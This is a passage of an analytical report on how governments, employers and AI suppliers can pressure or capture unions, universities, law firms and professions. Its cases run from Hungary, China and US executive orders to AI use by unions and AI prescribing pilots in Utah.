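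The European Union responded in December 2022 by barring 30 Hungarian institutions, including 21 universities, from new grants under Horizon Europe, its research fund, and Erasmus+, its exchange program. Government ministers left the boards soon afterward, but the lifelong seats remained. One academic complained to Science|Business that the ban fell on students and researchers "who have nothing to do with politics." Another academic, Kováts, supported the ban because the boards could abuse their power, but said that the government had used the ban to rally its voters against the EU.

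Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. On 29 May, Magyar and the European Commission agreed that Hungary would phase out the foundations and could rejoin Erasmus as early as the next academic year (Times Higher Education, *Hungary to rejoin Erasmus and ‘phase out’ university foundations*, 2026). If the reforms go ahead, the Commission will release about €16 billion, of which €2.2 billion depends on academic freedom, according to *Commission unlocks Erasmus+ cash for Hungary, Horizon could be next* (Pethő-Szirmai, 2026).

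By mid-July the government was recruiting new trustees for foundations it planned to abolish within a year. Experts told Times Higher Education that this would meet the EU's conditions quickly and give the government time to design a permanent replacement.

The EU also used money to change how universities were run, but it was not attempting capture if the test is who makes the decisions. It demanded limits on who could control the boards and did not ask to choose the trustees or the research. Universities still had little say and bore much of the harm.

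### Party cells and the union monopoly in China

The constitution of the Chinese Communist Party calls for a party organization in any association or workplace with three or more party members, the same threshold the Bolsheviks set for unions in 1919. In 2015 the party told its cells in "social organizations," the official term for charities, trade associations and similar bodies, to give their opinion on major decisions, large expenses and donations, and dealings with foreigners. Since 2018 the Ministry of Civil Affairs has required these bodies to write party building into their charters.

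In 2021 the Chinese Communist Party counted roughly 160,000 party cells in China's social organizations, which numbered about 900,000. Many small associations have too few party members for their own cell, so they may share one or receive visits from an outside party instructor. The figures do not measure how much the cells do. Some cells meet mainly to study speeches, and some charity founders have welcomed a cell because it reassures local officials.

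The party says its leadership keeps associations on the right political course and helps them develop healthily. Critics say a cell lets the party hear about sensitive decisions before they take effect, and that the party need not win a vote because everyone at the meeting knows who can withdraw the association's registration. Meanwhile, the government has cut many trade associations' formal ties to its ministries, so an association can become more independent of the state on paper while the party's presence inside it grows.

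Workers have even less choice. The law requires any new union to get approval from the union at the level above it, so every legal union belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which has about 300 million members. The federation does not depend on workers' dues, because employers contribute 2 percent of their wage bill. In 2018 employees of Jasic, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to set up a union branch. They first sought the official union's approval, but it turned against them and the company dismissed several organizers. Police then detained workers and the students who had come to support them.

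### American law firms under executive order

On 6 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against the law firm Perkins Coie, accusing it of "dishonest and dangerous activity," including its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to a court ruling on a later order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey soon followed. Although a law firm is a business and not an association, people who challenge a government in court need a firm willing to represent them.

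The orders restricted lawyers' access to federal buildings and officials and suspended their security clearances. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. This requirement threatened the firm's income from those clients.

Nine firms settled: Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie, Milbank, Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader. They pledged about $1 billion in free legal work for causes that Trump favored, according to Engstrom, Gelbach and Marcus in *How a Rule 23(b)(2) Class Action Could Save Law Firms from Trump*. Some settled before Trump had issued any order against them, much as German associations adjusted before the law required it.

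Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no earlier president had issued such an order. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the judge described a series of orders against firms that "did not bow to the current presidential administration's political orthodoxy." The Texas Lawbook reports that the judge in the Susman Godfrey case found illegal retaliation and a violation of free speech.

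The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 it told the appeals court that it was dropping the appeal, then changed its mind within 24 hours. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*, its lawyer said the case was about judges encroaching on the president's power to deal with racial discrimination and national security risks at some firms. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026) records that at the hearing on 14 May, the government argued that courts could not review the loss of a security clearance, even if the reason was a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. A lawyer who briefed reporters after the hearing thought clearances were one of the few points the government might win. In late July 2026 the four firms were still waiting for a ruling.

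### Why the firms did not stand together

Engstrom and colleagues explain the settlements as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by giving in, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held out. Suppose two rival firms each have business worth 100. The invented figures below show what one of them ends up with:

| | The rival resists | The rival settles |
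|---|---|---|
| The firm resists | 90 | 60 |
| The firm settles | 100 | 80 |

If its rival resists, a firm gets 100 by settling and 90 by resisting, because some of the rival's nervous clients switch to the firm that settled. If its rival settles, the firm gets 80 by settling and 60 by resisting. Both firms therefore settle and get 80 each, although they would have got 90 each if both had resisted.

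Paul Weiss is a good example. Its chair, Brad Karp, told staff that the firm had prepared to sue, but that even if it won, clients would still have thought it was unwelcome in Washington. He also said that other firms were soliciting its clients and lawyers. Departing partners who handle mergers can take their clients with them, and by then this kind of corporate work earned the firm more than litigation did. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Why Big Law Firms Aren’t Standing Together Against Trump’s Assault* notes that WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, which fought back, rely more heavily on litigation.

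Clients can change the calculation. Microsoft dropped Simpson Thacher in one case and hired Jenner & Block. If enough clients moved their work from firms that settled to firms that resisted, a firm that settled while its rival resisted might end up with 85 instead of 100. A firm would then do better to resist as long as its rival did too, and each would mainly need assurance that the other would resist, which associations are good at providing. Engstrom and colleagues think too few clients and partners have moved to make much difference. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (April 2026) argues that the firms that settled lost both clients and partners. Masnick's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026) reports that the legal commentator David Lat thought they had not done so badly.

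More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in 2025, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. Verdict's *Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms* (2025) argues that competition law would not have stopped firms from resisting together. Engstrom and colleagues propose a class action in which one firm sues on behalf of every firm that Trump might target. Members could not opt out, so no firm could win clients by staying in the president's favor. The suit would protect firms that are afraid to sue, but it could not make them accept clients the president dislikes.

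The American Bar Association, the largest national body of lawyers, has sued over what it calls a policy of intimidation. A judge let the case proceed in spring 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *ABA’s Trump ‘Law Firm Intimidation’ Suit Gets Greenlight*, 2026). On 1 July the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms, including those that had settled, for their communications with the presidential adviser who negotiated the deals. The department said it wanted the association to get this information from its members. Legal observers saw the subpoenas as pressure to drop the case, according to *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*, a page from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Some firms that had settled feared a new executive order if they objected.

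Eighteen scholars told the appeals court that the orders resemble tactics used in weakening democracies, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). Their *Perkins Coie v DOJ amicus brief* (2026) compares the United States with Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The orders do resemble those tactics, but they have not captured the profession. The deals have no legal force, the firms choose their own leaders, and all four trial judges ruled against the government. The pressure has still affected whom large firms represent. Some large firms have cut back on free immigration work, and small firms, which have less to fear, now handle a disproportionate share of cases against the administration, as Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports.

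### How widespread repression is

The Varieties of Democracy project asks several experts on each country how severely the government represses associations, from not at all to violently, and, separately, how far it controls which associations may exist. A statistical model then adjusts for some experts being harsher than others. By the project's count, freedom of association, which also covers political parties, was getting substantially worse in 22 countries in 2024.

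CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, scores countries from 0 to 100 on the freedom to associate, assemble and speak, then sorts them into five bands. In its 2024 ratings, 81 of 198 countries and territories were in the bottom two bands, "repressed" and "closed." About 72 percent of the world's people lived in those 81, nearly half of them in China and India. A change in one large country's rating can therefore move the population figure more than changes in dozens of small ones.

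Measures of repression can also miss a successful capture. A government does not need to harass a union that already obeys it, so China's official union federation would appear free of repression in a measure that covered only arrests and raids. The question about which associations may exist detects this kind of control better.

### Which methods need no violence, and which last

Turkey created its rival bars and Hungary its foundations by passing laws, without needing to arrest members of the bodies they were trying to weaken. In the American settlements, the threat of lost business was enough. Russia's label and China's party cells also usually work without arrests, but Melkonyants's sentence and the Jasic arrests remind people what can happen if they resist.

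Capture through a rival body is probably the easiest kind to undo, if the original body survives. Turkey's parliament could quickly restore the old delegate rules, and the large bar associations would still have their members, staff and buildings. The American court orders lifted the formal penalties within months, but they could not make large firms less cautious.

Transferring property is harder to reverse. Since 2020 Hungary's constitution has required a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the law on these foundations. It took a change of government and billions of euros in frozen funds to begin dismantling them, more than three years after the EU imposed its ban. Ferenc Laczó, a historian at Maastricht University, said in DUB's *The end of the Orbán era* that the universities' recovery could still take a very long time.

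Russia could repeal its law quickly, but that would not bring back the organizations that closed or the people who left the country. In China, voters cannot replace the party and workers cannot legally join a rival union, so only the party could loosen its control.

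## Who controls the AI that unions and associations use

A government can weaken an association by changing the law or cutting off its funding, but a company that supplies a union's AI could gain control only if the union came to rely on it. A union depends on a supplier if leaving would be slow or expensive, and the supplier has influence if its system or its money affects what the union decides. The union is captured only if it can no longer decide against the supplier.

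### How reliance could deepen

Suppose a drivers' union with 400 members puts a chatbot on its website and then gives AI more of its work each year. The table shows what outsiders could do at each step if nothing in the contract or the software stopped them.

| Work the union gives to AI | What the supplier could see or change | What an employer or government could learn from a leak or court order | How the union can check |
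|---|---|---|---|
| Answering members' questions | Who asks about strikes or dismissal, and the wording of the answers | Which members are unhappy | Compare answers with the contract |
| Keeping records | Grievances and witnesses, and which files a search finds | The union's evidence before a hearing | Keep separate copies |
| Advising officers | Which disputes look winnable, and which options come first | Plans for a campaign | Ask a lawyer or use another company's AI |
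| Summarizing members' opinions | What members would accept, and which complaints reach the officers | The lowest offer likely to pass | Read some of the replies, or hold a ballot |
| Drafting positions | Demands before members see them, and what the draft leaves out | The union's demands in advance | Let members amend the draft |
| Negotiating | The union's limits, and every concession | How far the union will go | Let members vote on the deal |

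The AI's work gets harder to check around the fourth step. A union officer can compare an answer about holiday pay with the contract in a minute, but she cannot fully check a summary of 400 replies without reading them all.

Reading a sample would catch large omissions. Suppose 60 of the 400 drivers complain about faulty brakes and the summary leaves this out. If the officer reads 30 replies chosen at random, she has less than a 1 percent chance of missing all 60 complaints. But a sample of that size can measure support for a pay offer only to within about 17 percentage points, so it would not expose a summary that turned 48 percent support into 52 percent. For a close decision, the union needs a ballot. To check summaries by sampling, the union also has to keep the original replies and choose the sample itself.

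Voting on the final deal gives drivers only a limited check on the AI. They can reject a bad offer, but they cannot tell whether the AI passed up a better one.

### What unions use AI for

The clearest examples are in the first three steps. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, describes several in *How are unions using AI?*. The teachers' union NASUWT tested a chatbot that answers questions about working conditions using only web pages the union has already approved. Teachers tend to call at lunchtime or after school, when advisers are busiest, so the chatbot leaves advisers more time for serious cases. Its narrow scope also makes it easy to check.

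*AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026) describes how a local with nearly 8,000 members, the largest in the Utility Workers Union of America, used AI to make years of grievance files searchable. The local can use them to find out whether one supervisor is behind a run of disciplinary cases, or whether a department keeps repeating the same safety violation. The national union is also adding AI to its contract database so that officers can compare wages and severance terms across employers before they bargain.

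This helps the union advise officers, but an employer would also find the same records very useful. Dillon, the union's executive vice president, does not name the company behind the system, so members cannot judge from his account who else might be able to read their grievances.

Other unions have considered this risk. The British union Prospect limited a staff trial to Microsoft's Copilot so that its data would stay in its own cloud service and not be used to train suppliers' models. Staff used Copilot for tasks such as spreadsheet formulas and minutes, but not with members. PCS, which represents civil servants, built a chatbot that lets workplace representatives practice asking a colleague to join the union. The TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* reports that all nine representatives who tested it saw value in it. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, under an agreement that OpenAI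 will not train on the chats. Other unions can copy the code for free, but not the model. PCS depends only mildly on OpenAI, because if it lost access it could connect a different model and test the conversations again.

The TUC has also used Copilot to draft a series of blog posts. According to the TUC's *What is digital trades unionism?*, a staff member had Copilot scan more than 330,000 words of the TUC's digital reports and guides and write the drafts. Probably nobody had read all of that material, which made Copilot useful but also meant that nobody was likely to notice if it missed something important. That risk is harmless in a blog series but would not be in a union's bargaining demands.

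Clear cases of a union letting AI summarize its members' opinions or negotiate for it are hard to find. Participants in the TUC's workshop suggested trying AI for summarizing governance discussions. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI* (2025) claims that unions use AI to forecast strikes and suggest negotiating moves, but it names no union that does. LRI also advises employers, who may hire more consultants if unions seem formidable. Employers are getting similar advice about using AI. *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), from Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents management, treats AI as part of bargaining strategy and says the remaining question is how to deploy it.

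The company with the most access to a union's information may be the software vendor rather than the developer of the AI model. Union Copilot's *SMS Terms & Consent* (2026) describes a service that carries and logs text messages between members and their shop steward. UnionHub offers AI across members' benefits, payments and messages, and sells its platform to employers and insurers as well as associations. A union considering UnionHub would want to know whether its members' employer is also a customer, and how UnionHub separates the two customers' data. Many unions would struggle to verify the answers because, as the TUC notes, most lack enough in-house technical specialists.

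### The teachers' academy

The largest known deal between AI companies and a union funds teacher training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has nearly 1.9 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*). CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI* lists $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and, for the first year, $500,000 from Anthropic. OpenAI says $2 million of its share is engineering help, computing and technical guidance. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States.

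The pledges come to about $2.40 a year for each AFT member. The union could probably replace that money if it had to, but the academy would find it much harder to do so.

The union defends the deal by arguing that AI is coming into schools anyway and teachers should help decide how. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) describes a workshop in San Antonio where teachers watched AI grade classwork and turn lesson plans into podcasts. One English teacher asked whether AI would replace teachers. Critics of the academy objected that the companies were paying for access to classrooms and for the endorsement of a union that teachers trust.

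In September 2026 the union got something in return when Microsoft signed a legally binding 30-page agreement with the academy on how its AI products handle data in schools (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Apart from some safety data, Microsoft may not use students' or teachers' data to train models. It must report breaches within 72 hours and may not offer students companion chatbots. Schools can export their data if they want to change suppliers, which reduces their dependence on Microsoft. The terms apply to existing contracts from 1 November. The AFT was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic when Microsoft signed.

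The agreement has gaps. Microsoft may use usage data from the tools to "improve products" after removing identifying details, and Sparks points to research showing that AI can often identify the people in such data. The terms also protect data in schools but not the AFT's own membership records. Microsoft made its promises to an academy that gets more than half of its pledged corporate money from Microsoft. The agreement allows audits and legal enforcement, but nobody yet knows whether the academy would sue its largest funder.

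### Whether the money has changed what unions decide

The AFT's New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, is a partner in the academy, but the affiliate's president, Michael Mulgrew, supports the city's one-year ban on students using AI in elementary, middle and most high schools. The ban deprives the academy's funders of users in the country's largest school district, so Mulgrew's support is good evidence that the funders do not control the affiliate.

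Other labor bodies have kept criticizing the industry. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has partnered with Microsoft since 2023. *Union Leaders Gear Up to Tackle AI in Future Talks* (Weykamp, 2026) reports that the federation still held a summit in spring 2026 to demand laws against AI surveillance and automated firing. In November the International Trade Union Confederation added OpenAI to its list of corporations undermining democracy, according to LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a collection of labor news.

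Influence over what a union discusses would be harder to detect. The academy exists to teach people to use AI, so its staff would have little reason to conclude that schools should mostly do without AI. Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers* describes a similar British pilot, in which a union helps teach AI skills as part of Google's effort to raise productivity. These unions might have chosen the same programs without the companies' help. To find out, someone would have to compare them with similar unions that took no money, and check which proposals never came up for a vote.

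So far the evidence shows mild dependence and some opportunity for influence. None of these deals meets the test for capture. Most are too recent to show what would happen in a serious conflict, such as a union calling for schools to cancel their contracts with a company that funds the union.

### Complaint lines that employers run

An employer does not need access to a union's AI if workers bring their complaints to the employer's AI first. AllVoices' *Chat GPT tool for HR Teams* advertises an assistant, Vera, that gives employees anonymous guidance before they file a complaint, including which issues to raise and how. AllVoices trains Vera on the employer's handbook and policies, according to its *AI assistant for employee relations*. A competitor, HR Acuity (2025), has launched an AI hotline that employees can use at any hour. These sales descriptions show what employers can buy, but not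 how many workers use it.

Such a service could help workers. A driver who would never confront her manager might report him to a chatbot. But if she asks whether she may discuss her pay with colleagues, a system built on the company's handbook may give her the company's preferred answer without mentioning her legal right to do so.

AllVoices' *The only Employee Relations software built for the AI era* promises that the software will also show employers which managers appear in several unrelated complaints, "before they escalate." The utility workers' local uses AI for much the same analysis. A union that found several complaints about one manager could bring the drivers together, but a company that finds them first can discipline the manager without any driver learning that others had complained.

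The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids American employers to dominate or support a labor organization. In *Communications Workers of America v. NLRB*, a federal appeals court considered T-Voice, a body that T-Mobile had set up in its call centers and that a union called an illegal company union. The court granted the union's petition and sent the case back to the labor board. An AI hotline may fall outside the rule, because the law defines a labor organization as something employees take part in, and a hotline has no members or representatives. An employer could then learn what workers are unhappy about without creating a body that might later oppose it.

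EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?* (2026) argues that companies increasingly use workers' data to stop them from organizing. In November 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Amazon uses an AI "risk" system to track union activity around the world, according to LabourStart. For most unions, the employer's AI is probably a more urgent danger than the supplier of the union's own chatbot, because an employer with a system like Amazon's has a clear motive to act on what it learns, while the supplier may not care whether members strike.

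### When people ask a chatbot instead

Unions could also lose members to chatbots unconnected to those members' employers. The TUC asks how appealing joining a union would be if a phone assistant could give convincing, tailored advice about work, whether or not the advice was good.

Many people already use AI this way. An employment law expert quoted in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) thinks tools such as ChatGPT may be contributing to a rise in complaints to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission. Whitehead's *Workplace Disputes Make Up 37% of Queries* (2026) reports that workplace disputes made up 37 percent of the questions put to one legal chatbot in South Africa in the first half of 2026. Many of these people may have had no union to ask, and neither case shows that anyone stopped paying dues.

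There is no sign in American figures of an exodus from unions. Unions represented about 16.5 million workers in 2025, up on the year before, and some were winning contract terms on AI, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Fear of AI may be drawing more people to unions than free AI advice draws away. Unions can also offer such advice as a membership benefit, using AI from an outside company. Savi (2025), for example, supplies an AI adviser on student loans to union members through Union Plus, a nonprofit that the AFL-CIO founded.

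### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best-measured case of people turning to AI instead of each other comes from programming. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. A company owns it, so it is not fully an association, but its users elect volunteer moderators and together built its collection of answers.

Programmers posted 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. ChatGPT cannot explain the whole fall, because the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, as Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. But the later decline was very steep. Tangermann's *Stack Underflow* reports a drop from over 21,000 questions in January 2025 to 3,607 in December.

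At first, AI seemed to be taking only the routine questions. Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, a Knowledge at Wharton article also copied by SUFE, a university, reports that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month. That gave some hope that people would keep bringing one another the hard problems, but by July 2026 the entire site was getting fewer questions a month than that increase.

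Programmers lost some bargaining power as use of the site fell. In June 2023, many volunteer moderators stopped work over a company policy that limited how they could remove AI-written answers. By August, the company had negotiated a new policy with them. Moderators could strike again, but with only about 47 new questions a day on the site, a strike would put much less pressure on the company.

AI may weaken unions and choirs less than groups that mainly provide answers, because their members want more from one another. In 2024 Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen compared Stack Overflow with Reddit forums on the same programming topics. ChatGPT's arrival reduced activity on Stack Overflow, but they found no similar decline on Reddit and suggested that its stronger social ties had protected it. By this reasoning, a union is most vulnerable if its members see it mainly as a source of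 advice.

It is less clear whether chatbots also reduce the time people spend together. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The heaviest users were lonelier at the end and socialized less. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show how much they would have socialized without one. A more useful trial for a union would give a chatbot to some members and not others, then compare the two groups' attendance at meetings.

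### The false research center in Latin America

AI can also help someone create a fake association. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that people in Russia had used ChatGPT to help run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators apparently controlled the center through an invented person and hired local researchers, who seem not to have known whom they worked for. Much of what the center published was these researchers' original work (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

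The wider campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the campaign the most complex operation of its kind.

The center was never independent, so it was not a captured institution. Its real employees made it convincing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another case that the company attributed to Russia, in which a self-described expert institute had filled its website with articles, many of them copied from real academics. Hiring people to do honest research is an old technique, and AI did not replace it at the center. OpenAI thought this operation and a separate Iranian one closely resembled operations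 from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The danger to real associations is indirect. If false research centers become common, officials and journalists may trust unfamiliar groups less, including honest ones with no famous members to vouch for them.

The case also shows unusually clearly what an AI supplier can see. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* has a section on the Russian group's internal reporting. OpenAI could therefore learn about the organization's internal business, and it could close the accounts. Few people would object to a company using this power against a covert propaganda campaign, but a union that drafted its strike plans in ordinary ChatGPT accounts would be exposed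 in the same way. PCS got a promise that OpenAI would not train its models on the union's chats, but that promise does not rule out OpenAI staff reading them.

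## Whether AI weakens the professions' power to refuse

Governments and employers often need doctors or lawyers for work that the law usually forbids anyone else to do. AI has begun to do some of this work, renewing prescriptions in Utah and preparing court claims in England. Whether doctors and lawyers keep their power to refuse depends partly on what AI can do and partly on who writes the rules for it.

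### What gives a profession its power

A license gives doctors a legal monopoly, so a hospital that loses its doctors cannot hire other people to prescribe. A code of conduct lists what members will not do, so a doctor who refuses an order can point to a rule instead of a personal objection. Other doctors enforce the code, and a doctor who breaks it may lose her license. The work also takes years to learn. The Nazis could not close the practices of the Dutch doctors who gave up their profession on paper, because nobody else could have treated their patients.

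In February 2006, a federal judge told California to change its lethal-injection drugs or have an expert monitor the execution of Michael Morales. Two anesthesiologists agreed to attend, then withdrew when they learned they might have to step in if Morales woke up, which the American Medical Association's code forbids. The state could not find a licensed replacement in time and postponed the execution indefinitely. Other states have found willing doctors or carried out executions without them, so a professional code makes a doctor's help harder to get but not impossible.

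A government can decree changes to most of what gives professions the power to refuse. Legislatures grant licenses and can waive them, and in 1933 the Nazis took over the professional bodies that wrote codes of conduct and disciplined members. AI might increase the supply of trained doctors, which no decree could do.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a twelve-month contract with the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

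A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks her prescription records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can renew nearly 200 common medications, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives, but it cannot start or change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

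Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. They review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. Then they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. A sample of that size shows roughly how often the AI is wrong but can easily miss rare mistakes. If 5 renewals out of 1,000 were unsafe, a doctor who reviewed a random 10 percent would miss all five about 59 percent of the time.

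The contract mainly suspends professional rules. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practicing without a license. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor named as the prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as she did not deal with the patient directly. Her name can therefore appear on a prescription she never considered without putting her license at risk. Injured patients can still sue, but Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a health law professor, who says it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs.

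Pharmacists keep more of their role. The system labels each renewal as AI-generated, and a pharmacist who doubts one can refer it to a doctor, though that doctor works with Doctronic.

The federal government could have objected, but the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So far Utah's doctors have lost little work to the system. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request.

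### What the medical board could do

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

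The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two offices pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity" and told it that such letters should come out of public meetings. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for physician oversight. The college and the American Medical Association had both warned against AI prescriptions (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026), but neither they nor the board could stop the pilot.

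The state had a reasonable case. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Utah Department of Commerce also argues that a one-year test provides evidence before anyone changes the law permanently. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that its errors were generally on the side of caution. Outside validation of the company's data was only beginning. Doctors also have an interest in keeping the work for themselves.

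The protest led officials to invite the board to review the pilot's results and to ask for its help evaluating about 40 new proposals. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that board members had been included in developing the next pilot.

### New prescriptions for acne

That pilot began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's system can issue a first prescription for mild to moderate acne after a questionnaire and a face scan, for $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. After that, doctors check a 10 percent sample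 each month and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names only the two state offices and the company as parties. These parties can change the plan by written agreement, without the consent of any medical body. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that, in the same month, Utah approved other pilots that could eventually provide care without human review.

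Medical rules written into a contract are easy to change. One drug has already been removed from Doctronic's list, probably for safety reasons, but a government could use the same kind of edit for other purposes. The list includes about ten contraceptives. A governor who wanted fewer people to use them would find it hard to persuade thousands of doctors to stop prescribing them. If the state could get them taken off the list, all AI renewals of contraceptives would stop at once. This would matter little today because patients could still see a doctor, but much more if most doctors had stopped handling renewals.

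Utah may soon restore some of what the contracts suspended. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November that defines "meaningful review." A clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it took effect, with the authority to reject it and enough time to judge it. Checking only a sample or checking afterward would not count, so only the first stage of each pilot would meet the standard. The later stages could continue under contracts with the state, but no contract could waive malpractice liability.

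The draft would also bar hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment. That would protect a doctor who refused to use one, though fear of lawsuits might still push her to follow its advice. In a study that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3 percent when the story didn't involve AI and 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. It fell to 48.8 percent when readers learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so doctors are better protected when juries know how often the AI is wrong.

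### An AI law firm in England

England has allowed AI into legal work while still requiring a license. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and its simplest letter cost £2 at launch. The client has to approve each step. The system does not propose case law, because AI models sometimes invent it. Philip Young, a solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and later check only a sample.

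Since 2007, the regulator has operated separately from the Law Society, which represents solicitors, so solicitors could not have vetoed Garfield. The firm still has to follow their profession's rules.

| Source of power | AI renewals in Utah | AI debt claims in England |
|---|---|---|
| License | The state waived it for the company | The firm had to obtain one |
| Code of conduct | A contract with the state sets most of the rules | The solicitors' code applies |
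| Discipline | Suspended for the named prescriber | Named solicitors answer for the AI's work |
| Work others cannot do | AI handles routine renewals | AI handles routine small claims |

In both places, AI reduces the need for professionals in routine work. Under the English approach, someone could still lose a license for carrying out an improper instruction. But if one solicitor supervises an AI that does the work of fifty solicitors, a government that wants to stop a kind of case needs to intimidate far fewer people.

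AI could also make lawyers more independent. For example, it could help the small firms that are challenging the Trump administration take on cases that once needed a large firm's staff.

### AI that refuses

If AI takes over professional work, it might also refuse some of the orders that professionals would have refused. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. Otherwise, it warns, people could use AI agents as perfectly loyal henchmen with no fear of prison.

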